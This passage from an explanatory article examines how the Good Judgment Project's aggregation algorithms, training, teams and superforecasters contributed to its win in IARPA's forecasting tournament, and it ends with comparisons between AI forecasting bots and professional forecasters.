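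Sevilla tested Neyman and Roughgarden's method on 899 questions from the public forecasting site Metaculus, using log-odds averages that gave recent forecasts more weight. The method improved the score from 0.116 without extremizing to 0.111. An extremizing factor of 1.55, which Sevilla had fitted to the same questions, also scored 0.111. Neyman and Roughgarden's factor came from theory and used no Metaculus outcomes, so overfitting cannot explain the improvement.

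Moving forecasts away from the base rate of 36%, instead of away from 50%, improved the score further, to 0.106. That result somewhat overstates the improvement because Sevilla calculated the base rate from the same questions. Neyman told Sevilla that the choice of *a* should ultimately be based on data.

Recent tests on AI forecasts give mixed results. *AIA Forecaster* calls Platt scaling essential for its system's best performance and shows that this correction is equivalent to a form of extremizing. But when Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, applied Platt scaling to forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the Brier score got 1.68% worse on questions released between May and July 2026. Averaging ten runs of the same forecaster improved it by 6.57%. The right amount of extremizing may depend on the forecasting system.

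Another approach is to ask forecasters for more than a probability. In *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025) cite earlier proofs that, even under natural assumptions, no way of combining probabilities alone can guarantee a better result than following a randomly chosen expert. They show that suitable extra questions make it possible to combine forecasts optimally when experts have independent but overlapping pieces of information. In the coin example, asking each forecaster which flip they saw would be enough.

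## The win over the rival teams and how much of it came from the algorithms

GJP produced the most accurate forecasts in both of the first two seasons. IARPA then dropped the other four teams and funded only GJP from the summer of 2013, so the teams competed for only two of the tournament's four years. After that, GJP was compared only with benchmarks, including a prediction market whose traders were US intelligence analysts.

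### The rival teams

George Mason University's team, DAGGRE, relied on a prediction market. The team included Robin Hanson, who had designed a kind of market that works even with few traders. Applied Research Associates ran the ACES project, which, like GJP, asked members of the public for probabilities.

Turner and Steyvers describe two early ACES models in *A Wisdom of the Crowd Approach to Forecasting*. Both treat people's forecasts as distorted versions of a probability that the crowd collectively knows, and are designed to correct the distortion. One model assumes a separate distortion for each question, and the other assumes one for each person. On a month of data from 817 people, the question model beat the plain average by 4.7%, and the person model beat it by 9.6%. Only 18 questions had closed by then, and Turner and Steyvers describe no test on outcomes that the models had not already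 used. Even if the 9.6% figure is accurate, it is less than half the 20% improvement that IARPA wanted by the end of the first year.

The ACES project also produced a way to find the people who improve a crowd's forecast. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen (2014) compare the crowd's score with and without each person. Suppose three people say 90%, 60% and 60%, and the event happens. Their average is 70%, which scores 0.18. Without the person who said 90%, the average falls to 60% and the score worsens to 0.32, so that person improved it by 0.14. Someone who copies the average contributes nothing by this measure, however good their own record is. GJP weighted people mainly by their own accuracy, which can reward a copier.

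GJP also had more forecasters. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, the government case study, reports that four of the five teams struggled to recruit and keep enough forecasters because the work took about an hour a week. Mellers told Luckbox that GJP recruited more people than its rivals and had better contacts for finding volunteers. The case study also reports that about 60% of GJP's forecasters had graduate degrees.

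### How big the lead was

Published figures for GJP's lead range from 30% to 78%, largely because they compare it with different things.

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, puts the lead over the other teams at 35% to 72%. The company credits the lead to superforecasters on its track-record page, so the figure probably describes the second season, the first to include them. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company, give the same range for GJP as a whole. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) puts the lead over other teams at 40%. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes Tetlock as saying that GJP beat its university-affiliated competitors, including Michigan and MIT, by 30% to 70%. Neither university is on IARPA's list of prime contractors, so they presumably took part under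 one of the listed organisations.

GJP's lead over the plain average of the control group was larger. Tetlock gives it as 60% in the first season, which already passed IARPA's fourth-year target, and 78% in the second. The case study gives it as about 70% after two years, which may be the average of Tetlock's two figures, and more than 70% by the end of the programme.

A lead of 70% means that if the control group's error was 0.40, GJP's was 0.12. If GJP's 72% lead over its weakest rival comes from the same season, that rival's error was about 0.43, slightly worse than the plain average it was supposed to improve on. The strongest rival, which GJP beat by 35%, would have scored about 0.18 and easily met IARPA's second-year target. These rough calculations from rounded figures suggest that other teams could beat the average but were far from certain to.

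### Training, teams and superforecasters

Tetlock and colleagues estimate that better recruitment and retention gave GJP's forecasters an advantage of roughly 10% over those on other teams. They estimate that training added about 10% compared with no training, working in teams or markets added about 10% compared with working alone, and the algorithms added 35% compared with an unweighted average.

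If each of these reduces whatever error the others leave, the total reduction is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.65), or 53%, and the algorithms account for by far the largest part. This total is only a guide, because the training figure comes from individuals' scores and the 35% from combined forecasts, and individuals' gains may partly disappear once their forecasts are combined. The breakdown also has no separate figure for superforecasters.

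The second-season experiment shows how much they mattered. GJP put the top five people from each of the first season's twelve groups into five teams of 12. It assigned other forecasters to work alone or in ordinary teams, with or without probability training. The table gives the average Brier scores that Mellers and colleagues report for individual forecasts on questions that stayed open at least a month.

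| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Elite teams (superforecasters) | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were more accurate in the first week of a question than trained ordinary teams were in the middle weeks. Teamwork helped at every stage. The benefit of training was smaller, and in this season it was statistically clear only in the middle weeks. It was harder to detect because some people in the "no training" groups had taken the scenario module the year before.

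Before GJP formed the elite teams, some experts it informally consulted expected the top forecasters to fall back towards the average, as people do when their success was luck. Mellers and colleagues found no sign of this. The superforecasters also worked much harder than everyone else. They made 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, and answered 95 questions on average, compared with 61. Their forecasts were therefore much more up to date, so a formula such as temporal decay had less to correct.

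GJP chose the superforecasters for their forecasting records, so the experiment cannot separate their skill from the effects of a flattering title and motivated teammates. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested giving ordinary forecasters a similar label to see whether they improved.

### Polls against markets

The clearest evidence for the algorithms comes from *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, which Atanasov, Ungar and six colleagues published in 2017. GJP randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to a prediction market or to prediction polls, in which people state probabilities and receive accuracy scores. Participants forecast 261 events over two seasons, apparently the second and third, which had 114 and 147 questions. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the analysis left out superforecasters, so superforecasters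 cannot explain the result.

In both seasons the market price was more accurate than the plain average of the poll forecasts. The team polls beat the market when the researchers applied temporal decay, weights for past performance and recalibration (here, extremizing). The team members' forecasts were the same in both comparisons, so the change in ranking came entirely from how the researchers combined them.

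Atanasov puts the polls' advantage at 10% to 20% in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* and offers three reasons. About twenty questions are enough to show who is skilled, and a formula can then give those people more weight. Accurate forecasters also tend to change their minds often and in small steps, which a formula can use as a sign of skill before their scores are available. Traders have to decide when they know more than everyone else, and people are bad at that. The polls' advantage was largest in the early stages of long-running questions.

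A later study, *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019), supports the idea that prices miss some of what traders know. It compared market prices with the probabilities that GJP's traders stated when asked directly. Combining the two gave more accurate forecasts than the prices alone.

However, part of the polls' advantage came from the type of market. In the 2017 comparison, a buyer had to find a willing seller, which is difficult when few people are trading. In the third season GJP also tried Hanson's design, in which software always quotes a price and adjusts it after each trade. For example, buying 100 shares when the price was $50 raised it to $59.87. Atanasov and colleagues found that this market was more accurate than the older type, especially on questions that attracted little trading. Hanson highlighted this result in *Elite-Only Financial Markets*,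 a blog post about their study.

In the fourth season, GJP compared Hanson's type of market with team polls, using both ordinary forecasters and superforecasters. The table gives the Brier scores of the combined forecasts on 136 questions.

| Method | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team polls with the full algorithm | 0.203 | 0.156 |

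The polls did slightly better in both columns, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Using superforecasters lowered the error by about 21%, even though the ordinary groups were more than three times as large.

Atanasov and colleagues also compared the algorithm with a plain average. The plain average of the superforecasters' forecasts had an error of about 0.173, 15% lower than the full algorithm's error with ordinary teams. The algorithm therefore reduced the superforecasters' error by roughly 10%. It helped ordinary teams less than switching to superforecasters would have, so it reduced their error by at most about a fifth.

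Both results are well below the 35% that Tetlock and colleagues give. Their figure may include people who worked alone, whose forecasts a formula can improve more because they have not pooled their information. It also comes from earlier seasons with different questions. The algorithms seem to have helped a good deal with an ordinary crowd and modestly with an elite one.

It is also hard to separate the contribution of the formulas from that of the forecasters. The fourth-season formula favoured people with good records so heavily that much of what it did was pick out skilled forecasters. AI Impacts makes a similar point, noting that individual superforecasters did almost as well as the algorithm.

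### The claim about intelligence analysts

In November 2013 the columnist David Ignatius wrote in the Washington Post that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. Many others, including Penn Today, have repeated this, usually as a claim about superforecasters.

For the comparison with intelligence analysts, people usually cite a 2015 study by Seth Goldstein, IARPA's programme manager, and three colleagues. It used 139 questions from the third season. The analysts traded in an internal market, the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which scored 0.23 (lower is better). GJP's best algorithm, "All Surveys Logit", scored 0.15, or 34.7% better. It weighted recent forecasts by each forecaster's accuracy, expertise and test results, then extremized the result.

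*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) reviews the evidence and points to two other results from the same study. GJP's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and the plain average of GJP's forecasts did notably worse. The reviewers conclude that the algorithm accounts for part of the 34.7%. Yagudin expects that applying the algorithm to probabilities from the analysts would close much of the gap, but nobody has published that test.

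Goldstein and colleagues chose the best of about twenty algorithms after seeing the results, which could make GJP look better than it was. They argued that the choice made little difference because several other GJP methods were within 2% of the best one.

Tim Oliver, who commented on the review, pointed out that the study never compared superforecasters alone with analysts, because All Surveys Logit combined forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. The reviewers had originally written that the study made this comparison, but they corrected the text. A representative of Good Judgment later confirmed Oliver's point. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler also accept it, and admit that imprecise wording on the company's website had added to the confusion.

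Oliver also argued that nobody had separated the algorithm's effect from other explanations. For instance, GJP paid its volunteers, and analysts may trust secret information too much. Christian Ruhl added that the analysts may have been forecasting outside their own subjects, in which case the result would be weak evidence about experts.

The comparison with GJP's own market has a further weakness, because in the third season all the active superforecasters were in the polls and none were in that market. They were a small part of the poll group, but they updated often and the algorithm gave more weight to accurate forecasters, so their influence was probably far out of proportion to their numbers. They may therefore account for some of the difference between GJP's polls and both markets.

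Tetlock's version of the claim, which AI Impacts quotes, is more careful. He says GJP beat the analysts' market by 25% or 30%, about the same margin by which superforecasters beat GJP's ordinary market. This supports a reasonable but indirect inference that superforecasters would probably have beaten the analysts' market too, if the two markets were equally good.

Ignatius cannot have relied on the full study, because fewer than a fifth of its questions had closed when he wrote. Ruhl says someone leaked tournament results to Ignatius.

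Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) describe the intelligence community's use of crowd forecasts in its reporting as negligible, and find this puzzling given how well the forecasts had performed.

### Ungar's view in 2014

When Muehlhauser interviewed him in 2014, Ungar gave much of the credit to practice. GJP's forecasters used their skills every week and got concrete feedback, including how their accuracy compared with other people's. He thought this mattered more than training them more often. GJP could not easily test the idea, because it gave all its forecasters feedback.

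The success of the 45-minute training module surprised Ungar, because many researchers had found that a full course in probability did not improve people's estimates. He thought the module worked because it taught specific ways to approach a forecast, such as starting from base rates, instead of the rules of probability. He said the best performers were people who worked hard, gathered a lot of information and thought carefully about it, rather than specialists. He called the superforecasters "super, but not magic" and expected them to be less accurate over longer periods.

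Ungar said little about his own algorithms, but Muehlhauser had asked mainly about training and about which forecasting methods suit which problems. Ungar said the choice of method depends largely on how much data there is. A statistical model can predict a city's energy use better than a person can, because it has thousands of past days to learn from. He thought computer models were mostly unsuited to geopolitics. Mali, for example, has had too few elections or coups to fit a good model, and it is not obvious which other countries are similar.

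He was talking about models that learn from records of similar events. Forecasting systems built on large language models can also read the news, and they have nearly caught up with skilled people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another test. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the superforecaster data in that comparison dates from 2024.

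Choosing a small group of good forecasters also helps with bots. When Wilson combined all 274 bots instead of the best ten, they trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.
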